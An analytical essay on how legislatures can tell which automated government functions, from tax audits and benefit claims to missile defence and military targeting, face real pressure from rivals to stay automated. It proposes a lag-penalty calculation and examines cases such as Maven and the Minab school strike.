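# Which government functions face real competitive pressure to stay automated

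## Automated government and what reversing it means

Governments use software, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI), to select tax returns for audit, sort work permit applications and propose military targets. A government function is automated if software makes the decisions, or prepares them so fully that officials rarely change them. People used to make most of these decisions, and sometimes a legislature wants them to do so again. The agency in charge may answer that it has to keep the automation because foreign states, hackers or fraudsters would exploit the slower pace of human decisions.

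Whether the agency is right depends on the task. If a ship's crew takes ten minutes to identify an incoming missile, the missile will probably hit first. It is much harder to name a foreign power that benefits when a passport renewal takes an extra week. Official arguments for AI tend not to distinguish between such cases. According to the Brookings study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Trump and Biden administrations both promoted AI in federal agencies as a way to improve services and to strengthen national competitiveness and security. That argument is general enough to cover both missile defence and passports, so a legislature has to test the agency's answer separately for each function.

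### Three degrees of automation

In the least automated case, software advises and an official decides. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses most of its fraud and compliance tools this way. The software gives a tax return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official reviews the output and decides whether to proceed, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

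At the next level of automation, software decides and an official signs. An immigration officer might, for example, open a batch of work-permit applications that software has marked for approval and confirm them all at once, signing the permits without deciding any of the cases. Canada uses AI to speed up routine, low-risk applications for work permits and passports, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). The note leaves open how closely an officer looks at each file, so it is unclear whether the AI advises officers or makes decisions for them to sign.

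In the most automated cases, software makes the decision without an official. For example, a tax office's computer can issue a fixed fine the day after a filing deadline. This doesn't require AI, because the degree of automation depends on whether a person or software makes the decision, and simple software can make decisions like this one.

Official categories are defined differently. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) classifies a decision as fully automated when the system makes it on its own. Its category of partial automation is much broader and includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision. That breadth makes sense for a rule meant to protect applicants, but it does not help a legislature that wants to know whether officers still decide anything.

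The United States uses a different test. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reserves its strictest safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, objected in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that a principal basis "can be really hard to tell" when software informs a human decision, and argued that it is easier to establish whether the software plays any part. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer classed as high-impact in 2025, including tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, agencies justified the change by saying the AI was not the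 principal basis for a decision.

A more direct check is to count how often officials depart from the software's answer. If they almost never do, the function is probably automated, whatever its label. But officials may also rarely overrule the software because it is rarely wrong. An agency can tell which is the case by slipping files with known errors into the queue and seeing whether officials catch them.

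A single function can also involve more than one degree of automation. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, processes 4 to 5 million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per investigator per day. The software advises investigators on the claims it flags, but in effect it decides alone that no investigator will look at the rest. A law requiring "a human decision" in every fraud case would not change this screening unless it also covered the claims the software doesn't flag.

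### What counts as a reversal

A reversal gives the decision back to officials who have the time, skill and authority to disagree with the software. An officer who must clear 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each and will mostly accept the software's recommendation. So will an officer who has never judged a file without a score attached, or one who must justify every disagreement to a supervisor but never has to justify agreeing. Adding a signature under these conditions moves a function from "software decides alone" to "software decides and an official signs". The function is still automated, but the agency can now blame the official for mistakes.

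A supplier swap replaces one company's AI with another's. Some agencies now design their systems to allow this. Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said the bureau designs its uses of AI to work with any vendor's model: "We can plug and play" (FedScoop, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). A swap can solve real problems, such as a steep price or dependence on a single firm, but it doesn't move any decisions from AI to officials. A legislature that only bans a particular vendor should expect another vendor's AI to replace it.

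Withdrawing a tool is not necessarily a reversal either. In 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US deportation agency, retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019. The software rated people living outside detention while their immigration cases were pending, from one to five, on how likely they were to abscond. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports the retirement, along with a guess by Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings that the tool had not helped as intended. The retirement is a reversal if officers with adequate time and training now make that judgement, but only a supplier swap if a different program makes it.

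Some lawyers would keep the automation and improve the oversight. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that the expertise agencies need to handle complicated problems has long made their decisions hard for courts and Congress to follow. He thinks AI could ease this problem by helping overseers examine large records cheaply. Under his proposal, each system would have a dossier on its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. A significant change to the model would trigger new legal procedure, and courts would defer to agencies that audit their AI properly. This is a serious alternative for a legislature that objects because it cannot understand what an agency does. It offers less to one that thinks a person should make the decisions, because the software would still make them.

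### Rivals, budgets and backlogs

Competitive pressure to automate exists because a rival would exploit a slower or less accurate government. A rival is any outside party that would gain from this, such as another state, a hacker, a tax evader or an organised fraudster. Domestic pressure to automate comes from budgets, backlogs, vendors or politicians, and would exist even if the country had no rivals.

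Domestic pressure to keep a function automated can be very strong. FedTech reports that an automated system helped the US Department of Veterans Affairs cut the average time to process a benefit claim from 141 days to 81, and that the department's backlog fell below 100,000 for the first time since 2020. Those are large gains for people waiting on a disability payment. The department reported 94% accuracy when it counted each issue within a claim, but 83% when it counted whole claims. However, no hostile party benefited from the slower processing. If Congress wanted officials to do this work unaided at the same speed, the obstacle would be the cost of hiring them.

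The IRS faces both kinds of pressure. Its inventory for June 2025 listed 126 active AI uses, which GAO breaks down into 43 for tax compliance and fraud detection, 59 for internal efficiency and 24 for taxpayer services. The compliance tools face a rival, because people who cheat on their taxes gain when the agency audits the wrong returns. There is no obvious rival for the chatbot that answers employees' questions about their benefits, or for the software that translates a 60-year-old programming language into a modern one. The pressure to keep those tools comes from the agency's budget. In 2022 Congress granted the IRS about $79.4 billion in multiyear funding, and later laws reduced the amount it can spend to about $25.9 billion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for part of the agency's staff losses, according to FedScoop.

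Both pressures can also apply to the same tool. Tax evasion makes good audit selection valuable, and a shortage of auditors makes it more so, because each wasted audit uses a larger share of the agency's capacity. An IRS official who defended audit software by pointing to evaders would be telling the truth but leaving out the shortage, which Congress could fix with an appropriation.

The narrower definition requires an identifiable party that would exploit slower or worse decisions in the function itself. Someone who sees competition everywhere will object that this line is artificial, because old computer code slows the tax agency, which weakens the treasury and leaves the state worse placed against other states. Such indirect rivalry is real, and theories of why states automate differ on how much weight it deserves. But a definition that included it would also cover road repairs and school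 meals, and would no longer help anyone choose between functions. A sceptic who thinks that agencies invoke rivals mainly to protect their budgets should accept the narrower test too, because it can also show that an agency's claim is justified.

The source of the pressure matters because a legislature can relieve domestic pressure by itself, by paying for more staff or tolerating a longer queue, but it cannot eliminate a rival.

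### Adoption in 2026

OMB's inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses that US federal agencies reported for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, as Caputo notes. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports growth of 105% in a year, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' figure of 69% is better because it uses the final 2024 total of 2,133, which appears in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

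Even 69% overstates the change. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting but had not greatly changed its actual use. Without NASA, the total grew by about half. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or had not reached deployment.

The inventory is too small in other respects. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, where the argument that competition with rivals requires automation is most plausible. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies group common commercial products instead of listing each use. Agencies may also withhold sensitive uses. GAO found that 65 of the IRS's 126 uses were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, and that some tools for building criminal cases were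 missing even from the internal list. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, and by August Noyes was citing 139 approved uses, though some of those may be newer than the January list.

Canada's register is the closest official comparison because it also counts national government systems at every stage from early research to full operation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced this register, the country's first public one, in November 2025 (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). It covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions but omits AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers.

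Neither country's total measures how many decisions software makes, because a meeting summariser and a system that screens millions of claims can each count as one entry. The Dutch register is somewhat more informative because it sorts algorithms by their effect on people. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 published descriptions from all tiers of government, including 41 high-risk AI systems and 653 "impactful" algorithms, which have direct legal consequences for people or influence how the state classifies them. The register contains little about military use. The Dutch defence ministry reported in a 2025 letter, published on the state's website Officiële Bekendmakingen, that it knew of no high-risk systems of its own under the European Union's AI Act, which exempts purely military AI.

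### Seven functions and an order of work

Seven functions cover most of the range between targeting and benefit claims. The last column of the table gives a first guess at each function's rival, and evidence may show that guess to be wrong.

| Function | A decision software can make or prepare | Who might gain if it slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Military command | Which target to strike | Opposing forces |
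| Intelligence | Which intercepted messages an analyst reads | Foreign states, armed groups |
| Cyber defence | Which connection to block | Hackers, foreign states |
| Tax collection | Which return to audit | Tax evaders |
| Welfare eligibility | Who qualifies for a benefit | Organised fraudsters |
| Licensing | Who may build, trade or practise | Nobody obvious |
| Courts | Whether to release a defendant before trial | Nobody obvious |

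The first step for each function is to check whether it faces a rival. If it doesn't, the agency can't tell the legislature that competition requires automation, and only the argument about money and waiting times remains. If there is a rival, the next step is to estimate the lag penalty, which is the expected yearly loss from a rival exploiting slower or worse decisions after a reversal. This usually means dividing the function into tasks, because a few of them tend to account for most of the penalty. For example, an attack on a network may have to be blocked within seconds, but officials can take longer to decide which foreign government to accuse.

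The switching cost is the one-off cost of hiring, training, new procedures, ended contracts and temporary backlogs. It needs to be counted separately from the lag penalty, which recurs. A reversal that costs $20 million once and loses $50 million a year looks cheaper in its first year than one that costs $200 million once and loses $5 million a year, but its total cost is higher after the fourth year.

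Design comes last because it depends on the other three answers. An agency might return most of a function to officials but leave tasks with a large lag penalty to software. It might also move in stages while it rebuilds the staff, skills and records it needs to do the work without the AI system.

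## How to tell whether a function faces competitive pressure

Scholars disagree about how many government functions face pressure from rival states. Some think a state that keeps human officials in any function, even issuing building permits, will fall behind a state that doesn't. Others think rivals can exploit slowness only in military functions and the functions that fund them. A third group suspects that governments talk about races with rivals mainly to get what they want at home. Legislators who already hold one of these beliefs will tend to accept or reject an agency's claim of competitive pressure before looking at the task, so it helps to know the reasons for each belief.

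### Competition in every function

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case, arguing that states relying on people for "defense, economic development or regulation" may fall behind states that give more power to AI. AI systems work around the clock, and a government can copy them instead of training new staff for years. When one state uses them well, its neighbours have to follow or accept a weaker position. The paper describes the same process among companies, where a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. The process also reinforces itself, because once people expect software to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it and employers stop investing in their skills. A government that waited too long to reverse automation might no longer have people able to make the decisions.

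The people who make this argument fear that it is true, so a legislator can't dismiss it as a sales pitch for AI. They argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that a government that needs its citizens less has less reason to listen to them.

In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, McBride (2025) of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, applies similar reasoning to everyday administration. He sees the United States, China, the European Union and India competing to design the bureaucracies of the future, and expects defence to depend increasingly on governments that make better decisions faster. Much of the advantage he describes comes from exports, because a country gains influence over the rules when others use its systems. China sells "smart city" systems abroad, and many developing countries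 have adopted Indian software for digital government.

That is a plausible way to gain power, but governments would gain it by building systems that others want, and those systems don't have to take decisions away from officials. Digital identity and data exchange, where McBride rates Europe highly, would help a caseworker as much as they would help a program that replaced her. He also thinks Europe's regulation has put it in a good position to shape how governments use AI, and if he is right, a state can sometimes compete by restricting software.

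The history of electricity provides better evidence for a broad view. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies electricity's effect on armies and navies up to the end of the First World War. It treats electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads to most industries and needs changes in other technologies before it delivers its full benefits. Armed forces gained searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns, along with factories that could produce more weapons. They did not get the electric rays of destruction that writers at the time had predicted.

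Armed forces could not do this alone, because most of the expertise was in civilian industry. Before the war, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The Army ran its coastal forts on direct current until the cost of separate power systems led it to move towards the alternating current that commercial utilities used.

The Russian army suffered for lacking such an industry. The military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms, and in 1904 it pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg, at the start of the First World War, its forces lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages. The Germans read their marching orders and captured 100,000 men.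 Russia's navy came much closer to matching Britain's in submarines, which required a small group of specialists but no broad electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe use that comparison to argue that general backwardness doesn't explain the army's failure, though they acknowledge the limits of a single case.

If AI resembles electricity, a country that adopts it slowly in civilian life could be weaker in war. But in the electricity case, Russia lacked engineers, factories and suppliers, and a benefits office that takes two weeks longer to process a claim does not obviously reduce any of these. The case gives more reason to worry about functions that support industry, such as issuing visas to engineers, than about government in general.

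### Competition in some functions

Structural realism, a theory of international politics, starts from the observation that no world government protects states from each other. Each state has to look after itself, and states tend to copy the methods of successful rivals because those that don't may lose the next war. The theory gives good reason to expect copying in weapons and military organisation, but much less in fishing licences, where a state can be slow for decades without another state taking advantage.

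A related theory, military-economic adaptationism, holds that military and economic competition keeps societies on a narrow set of technological paths, because societies that take other paths lose out. The theory also allows that people have some choice in how they use a technology, depending on the scale. Competition may leave little choice across all the great powers over a century, but politicians, managers and engineers have a good deal within one agency over five years. For example, the US Navy could have adopted radio as early as 1899 but, as Ding and Dafoe recount, took 15 years to integrate it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

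McBride calls the transformation of bureaucracy by AI inevitable, and over fifty years he may be right. But under the theory, a legislature is still free to choose who should judge planning appeals next year.

Taxation is the clearest case of a civilian function that rivals have shaped. Tilly (1985) argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that European rulers fought to hold off competitors and needed money to do it. They could seize it in the short run, but in the long run they needed regular taxes and lenders who could arrange credit. In his account, the interaction of war, taxes and capital produced the national state, which none of the rulers had planned. Military rivals can therefore put competitive pressure on a tax office.

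Tilly also attributed the differences between European states to how hard their taxes were to collect, how expensive their armed forces were and how much fighting they had to do. In his account, competition made revenue necessary but left rulers several ways to raise it. By analogy, a modern treasury may need good tax collection without needing software to make every decision. Tilly offered the essay as a sketch, with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better as a source of hypotheses than as proof. The link between war and tax can also weaken, as when the United States paid for its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq largely by borrowing.

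### Races as cover for domestic aims

Tilly also gave sceptics one of their best arguments. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to reduce it, and claimed that governments commonly "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of war. A legitimate protector, in his account, provides protection people need, has little control over the danger and charges no more than others would. An agency can fall between the two if the hackers it describes are real but it asks for far more automation than is needed to stop them.

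Kulveit and colleagues name two domestic motives for automation alongside international competition. The first is that software can process files more cheaply and consistently than officials. The second is that a government that can control the software relies less on officials, who might take bribes, build up a power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. A minister is unlikely to give that last reason in public. It is easier to defend automation as necessary for national competitiveness, and the secrecy around security work makes that claim hard to check.

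Recent American experience shows how strong domestic motives for automation can be. In *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders examined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had unofficially led. They concluded that its vision of AI in government was more about consolidating power than benefiting the public, and that it had saved little money and produced few successful examples of automation. DOGE also planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders note that Ireland has used people to revise its old statutes, so a government can tidy its rulebook without AI.

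Their essay shows a government pursuing automation for domestic reasons, so a legislature has good reason to check the claim when the same government says that rivals leave it no choice. The essay is not about rivalry between states, and it does not show that anyone used a foreign race as a pretext. When they warn the American left that rejecting AI altogether would risk "unilateral disarmament", they are referring to domestic politics.

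An agency that wants a bigger budget may also be under attack, so its motives are a reason to ask for evidence but don't settle whether the pressure is real. The evidence has to come from the task itself. Four questions cover most of what to look for: who the rival is, how the government's delay becomes the rival's gain, how soon and how large the loss would be, and whether human decision-making actually causes the delay. They work best in that order because the early ones take little effort to answer and can end the inquiry.

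### Who is the rival?

The agency should be able to name a rival and say what that rival would do. "Our adversaries" is too vague to check, but the agency can check "groups that file refund claims under stolen names" against police records. People who make mistakes on a form also cost the government money, but they aren't rivals because they aren't looking for a weakness to exploit.

An intelligence service may have good reasons not to name its rival in public, but it can still name one to a legislative committee in closed session. If it can't do so even there, it has no basis for claiming that it faces competitive pressure.

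A function that faces no competitive pressure may still have a good reason to automate. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, gives the example of the US Postal Service, which has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and argues that pausing them to satisfy new rules on AI would cripple the service. That sounds right, and it would be a strong argument against giving the work back to people. But the argument is about the cost of sorting mail, not competitive pressure, because no foreign state would gain from American letters arriving late.

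### How does delay become the rival's gain?

Whether a function faces competitive pressure often depends on what happens while an official is deciding. Delay tends to help a rival when events continue without a decision, as when a hacker inside a network keeps copying files. If nothing can happen until the official decides, delay tends to hurt only the applicant.

Legislatures can change which of these applies. If the law requires a tax agency to pay refunds within three weeks, a fraudster gains when officials haven't reached his claim by the deadline. If the law lets the agency hold a suspicious refund until someone has examined it, he gains nothing from the delay, but honest taxpayers whose refunds look suspicious will wait longer.

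Indirect claims should be examined the same way, one step at a time. If officials took two months longer than software to approve work visas for engineers, and the delay put off 2% of 10,000 applicants a year, industry would lose 200 engineers a year. The agency would then have to explain how many of them would have worked in fields that matter for military or economic strength, whether employers could replace them, and which rival would benefit. Someone who thinks every function faces competitive pressure can make this case for some functions, but has to show each step.

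### How soon and how large is the loss?

A slow decision can cause losses within seconds or only after decades. In American manufacturing, according to Ding and Dafoe, electrification did not take off until the 1920s, four decades after major advances such as the dynamo and the light bulb. Even the leading armed forces did not widely adopt key electrical innovations until just before the First World War. If AI follows a similar timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects could come as late as the 2050s.

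That date is very uncertain. Ding and Dafoe warn against confusing rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption, so better AI models alone would not prove them wrong. But the wait could be much shorter, because a government can install AI on computers and networks it already has, while electrification required new power stations and rebuilt factories.

When a loss builds up over ten years, a government has time to try reversing automation, measure the results and automate again if they are bad. It doesn't have that time in tasks where the first mistake sinks a ship. But the time helps only if the country can catch up once it notices the problem. When war cut off Russia's imports, its industry could not make the missing electrical equipment, even with government help. A slow loss is therefore safer to risk where an agency could restore its software within months than where a whole industry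 would have to recover.

### Is human decision the cause of the delay?

The useful comparison is between the few seconds the software needs and the time an official spends on the same task. Agencies often use the total time a case takes under the old system instead. If a permit takes 90 days and an official spends two hours reading and deciding, the rest of the time goes to queues, missing documents and approvals from other offices. Software that makes only the final decision saves those two hours of work. It will also shorten the queue if a shortage of officials caused it, but so would hiring more officials.

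Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, writes that much delay in American government comes from procedure. The law on federal information security lists about 300 security measures, from which technical teams are supposed to choose the ones that suit their project. But managers routinely make them adopt all 300, which can add months or years to a project. Managers higher up usually lack the expertise to know which measures matter, and nobody wants to be responsible for leaving one out. Pahlka also cites a GAO finding that making a rule through public notice and comment takes four years on average.

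Hiring can suffer from the same problem. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, and the team that ran it wanted to hire him. The personnel office rejected his application because it did not see how the programming languages on his résumé matched the job description. It advised him to sell computers at an electronics shop for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

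In both examples officials were slow because the system discouraged them from using their judgement. That suggests a well-designed reversal that gives officials the authority to decide could sometimes make an agency faster. The examples concern hiring and building software, so they don't prove that benefit claims or audits are slow for the same reason. Pahlka wants government to become better at using AI, and her account also suggests how a reversal law could fail. A law that required officials to decide every case but sent each decision through five supervisors would slow the agency down without adding much judgement.

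In other tasks, the person really is the bottleneck. Nobody can inspect every connection to a large network, however well the agency organises the work. An agency can show that a task is limited in this way by timing each step and testing how fast trained staff with good tools can work.

### Calculating the lag penalty

The answers to these questions provide the inputs for the lag penalty, which is the yearly chance that a rival exploits the gap multiplied by the loss if it does:

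lag penalty = *p* × *L*

The gap is the difference between automated and human decisions, so *p* must be the added chance of losing to a rival because of the reversal. Rivals sometimes beat software too, and those losses would happen without the reversal.

An imaginary tax agency has automated two tasks, saving $10 million a year in wages on each. Software now blocks suspicious refunds and decides which taxpayers may pay what they owe in instalments. The figures are invented.

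The law gives the agency three weeks to pay a refund. A fraud ring gets through on a large scale in one year out of ten with the software, and in six years out of ten with officials, who can't check every suspicious claim in time. Returning the work to officials therefore adds 50 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $120 million loss. Slower decisions on instalments would be less useful to a rival. A few organised tax evaders might use the extra weeks to move assets abroad, adding a 2% chance each year of a $10 million loss.

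| Task | Yearly wages saved by automation | Added yearly chance of exploitation | Loss if it happens | Lag penalty per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping suspicious refunds | $10 million | 50% | $120 million | $60 million |
| Deciding on instalments | $10 million | 2% | $10 million | $0.2 million |

Including the lag penalty, returning refund checks to officials costs $70 million a year, while returning instalment decisions costs $10.2 million, almost all of it wages. Both figures exclude the one-off switching cost. Refund checks are therefore an exposed task, unlike instalment decisions, though a budget office that looked only at wages would treat the two alike.

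The probabilities will usually be rough, so it helps to check how wrong they would have to be to change the answer. For refunds, the lag penalty exceeds the wage saving unless the added chance is about 8% or lower. For instalments, even a chance ten times higher would produce a penalty of only $2 million. A change in the law could matter more than a better estimate. If a new law let the agency hold suspicious refunds for two months, and this cut the added chance to 5%, the penalty would fall from $60 million to $6 million.

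The penalty can also be negative. Fraudsters who learn what the software checks for can repeat the same trick in thousands of claims, and experienced officials might notice. If they did, human decisions would reduce the government's losses, and the existence of a rival would be a reason for reversal.

The formula is least reliable for rare disasters. If slower decisions have a one in 1,000 chance each year of leading to a $2 trillion loss in a war, the penalty is $2 billion. At one in 100,000 it is $20 million, and nobody can tell from the historical record which chance is right. Realists disagree about a similar question, whether states respond to the mere possibility of attack or to its likelihood. Multiplying by *p* assumes that likelihood is what matters. An agency that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss should explain where the chance comes from, such as past attacks or exercises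 in which one team plays the rival. It should also report expected deaths separately, so that readers don't have to accept a particular price for a life.

### Signs of an unsound claim

A legislature can often spot a weak claim of competitive pressure without any calculation. The clearest sign is that the agency names no rival, or names a country without saying what that country would do with the extra time.

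Another sign that a function faces little competitive pressure is that the whole loss from slow service falls on the people who use it. Schneier and Sanders report that about 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, and they suggest that AI could help by doing a preliminary review of documents. Those deaths are a powerful reason to speed up decisions, and a government would be wrong to ignore them to keep its officials busy. But no rival gains from them, so the legislature can choose whatever gets people their money soonest, including simpler forms or looser rules of evidence.

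The hardest misleading claim to catch is one that uses a single urgent task to justify automating an entire agency, because the task really is urgent. The head of the imaginary tax agency could truthfully testify that returning all decisions to humans would expose the country to $60.2 million a year in losses to fraudsters and evaders. Refund checks account for $60 million of that. A legislator who asked for the figure task by task would learn that officials could take back the instalment decisions with hardly any gain to fraudsters or evaders.

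## Military command and intelligence

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, he called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

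That sentence compares two risks without estimating either, and Hegseth applied it to the whole department. One of his seven priority projects develops AI agents, programs that do tasks with little supervision, for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another brings agents into office work. He wants the department to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and exercises that use little AI face a budget review. Project leaders must report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI, but he did not ask them to count its mistakes.

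Other officials share his view. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Such statements are good evidence of what American leaders believe, and they may lead Chinese or Russian commanders to hurry their own programmes, but they don't show that slower decisions lose battles.

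Some of the delay that Hegseth wants to remove comes from approving software, not from officers' decisions in combat. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve new software for their networks. The department could cut that to 30 days and still have officers choose every target.

The four questions about rivals, delay, losses and causes give different answers for different military tasks. The times in this table are rough.

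| Task | Time usually available | Would a rival gain if people decided? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a missile or drone | Seconds to minutes | Yes |
| Striking a target that moves | Minutes to hours | Often |
| Striking a fixed target | Days or longer | Rarely |
| Planning a campaign | Days to months | Rarely |
| Releasing nuclear weapons | Minutes | Much less than the clock suggests |
| Managing personnel | Weeks | No |
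| Managing supplies | Days, or hours in war | Sometimes, in war |
| Sorting imagery and intercepts | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Judging a rival's intentions | Days to months | Rarely |

### Missile and drone defence

A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds. In that time a ship's crew has to notice it, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and fire early enough to hit it at a safe distance. A practised crew may manage this for one missile but not for twenty at once. The rival is the attacker, and the loss of a ship is immediate and permanent. The US Navy has therefore had guns since about 1980 that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without an order for each shot. Returning the decision to fire to people would carry a large lag penalty, so defending ships against missiles is an exposed task.

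Faster decisions don't solve the problem of identifying targets. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. That case is a fair argument for automation, but automated systems have also misidentified aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries that relied heavily on automatic operation shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

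A commander can reduce this danger by deciding in advance where and when the automatic mode runs. She might allow it only against objects that fly too low and too fast to be airliners. She still makes the judgement, but hours before the attack, when she has time to think.

Radio jamming has created pressure to automate small attack drones in Ukraine. The operator usually steers the drone by radio while watching video from its camera, but jamming can cut that link in the last few hundred metres before the target. Some developers responded with software that locks on to a target the operator has already picked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Others kept the operator in control by connecting the drone with a long fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't block, though the cable adds weight and limits range.

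In both designs the operator still chooses the target. Jamming therefore creates strong competitive pressure to automate steering or replace the radio, but much less to automate the choice of target. Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) said it leaves the final strike decision to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of the companies, said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

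Companies have an obvious reason to tell a reporter that people remain in charge. Matviyuk also wants drones to rely less and less on their operators, and he thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against forces in the open. If jamming cut the link before the operator could see a target, there would be pressure to automate the choice of target too. So far, though, firms in a war for national survival have found practical reasons to leave that choice to people.

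### Target selection

The war between the US and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provides evidence on automated target selection. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, an algorithm ranks the weapons that could hit them, and the user can order a strike from the same screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an estimated ten times as many as they could have struck without it.

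The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The research relied on interviews and an exercise in which soldiers fired at practice targets and no enemy tried to deceive them. The difference in staffing also reflects twenty years of ordinary progress in computers and networks. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development in the corps, has claimed a smaller saving for planning. He said Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying a report in The Economist.

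Even the smaller saving is large, but much of it comes from automating the collection of information. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A reversal could keep the shared map and data feeds while giving officers the time and authority to choose targets. It would need more people than Maven does now, but not necessarily 2,000.

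Army leaders instead plan to use the time they save to make more decisions. Probasco describes their goal as 1,000 decisions an hour on which targets to strike and which to dismiss. In a cell of 20 people, each person would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. An officer at that pace can notice an obvious mistake but can't look into a suspected one.

A strike on the first day of the Iran war shows what can go wrong. Two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 168, and most of the dead were children. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, O'Connor reports, so the account below relies largely on officials who spoke to journalists.

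The school stood on land once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The targeting platform also displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN officials ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency".

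Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* lists several causes given by officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg. They said the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to check targets, the department had cut the staff who work to protect civilians, and some officers relied on Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts do not establish that software chose the school.

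Minab should therefore be treated as evidence about haste, not as a case of AI deciding to bomb children. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The United States would have lost almost no military advantage by checking the school, because the building had been there for years and Washington chose the day the war began.

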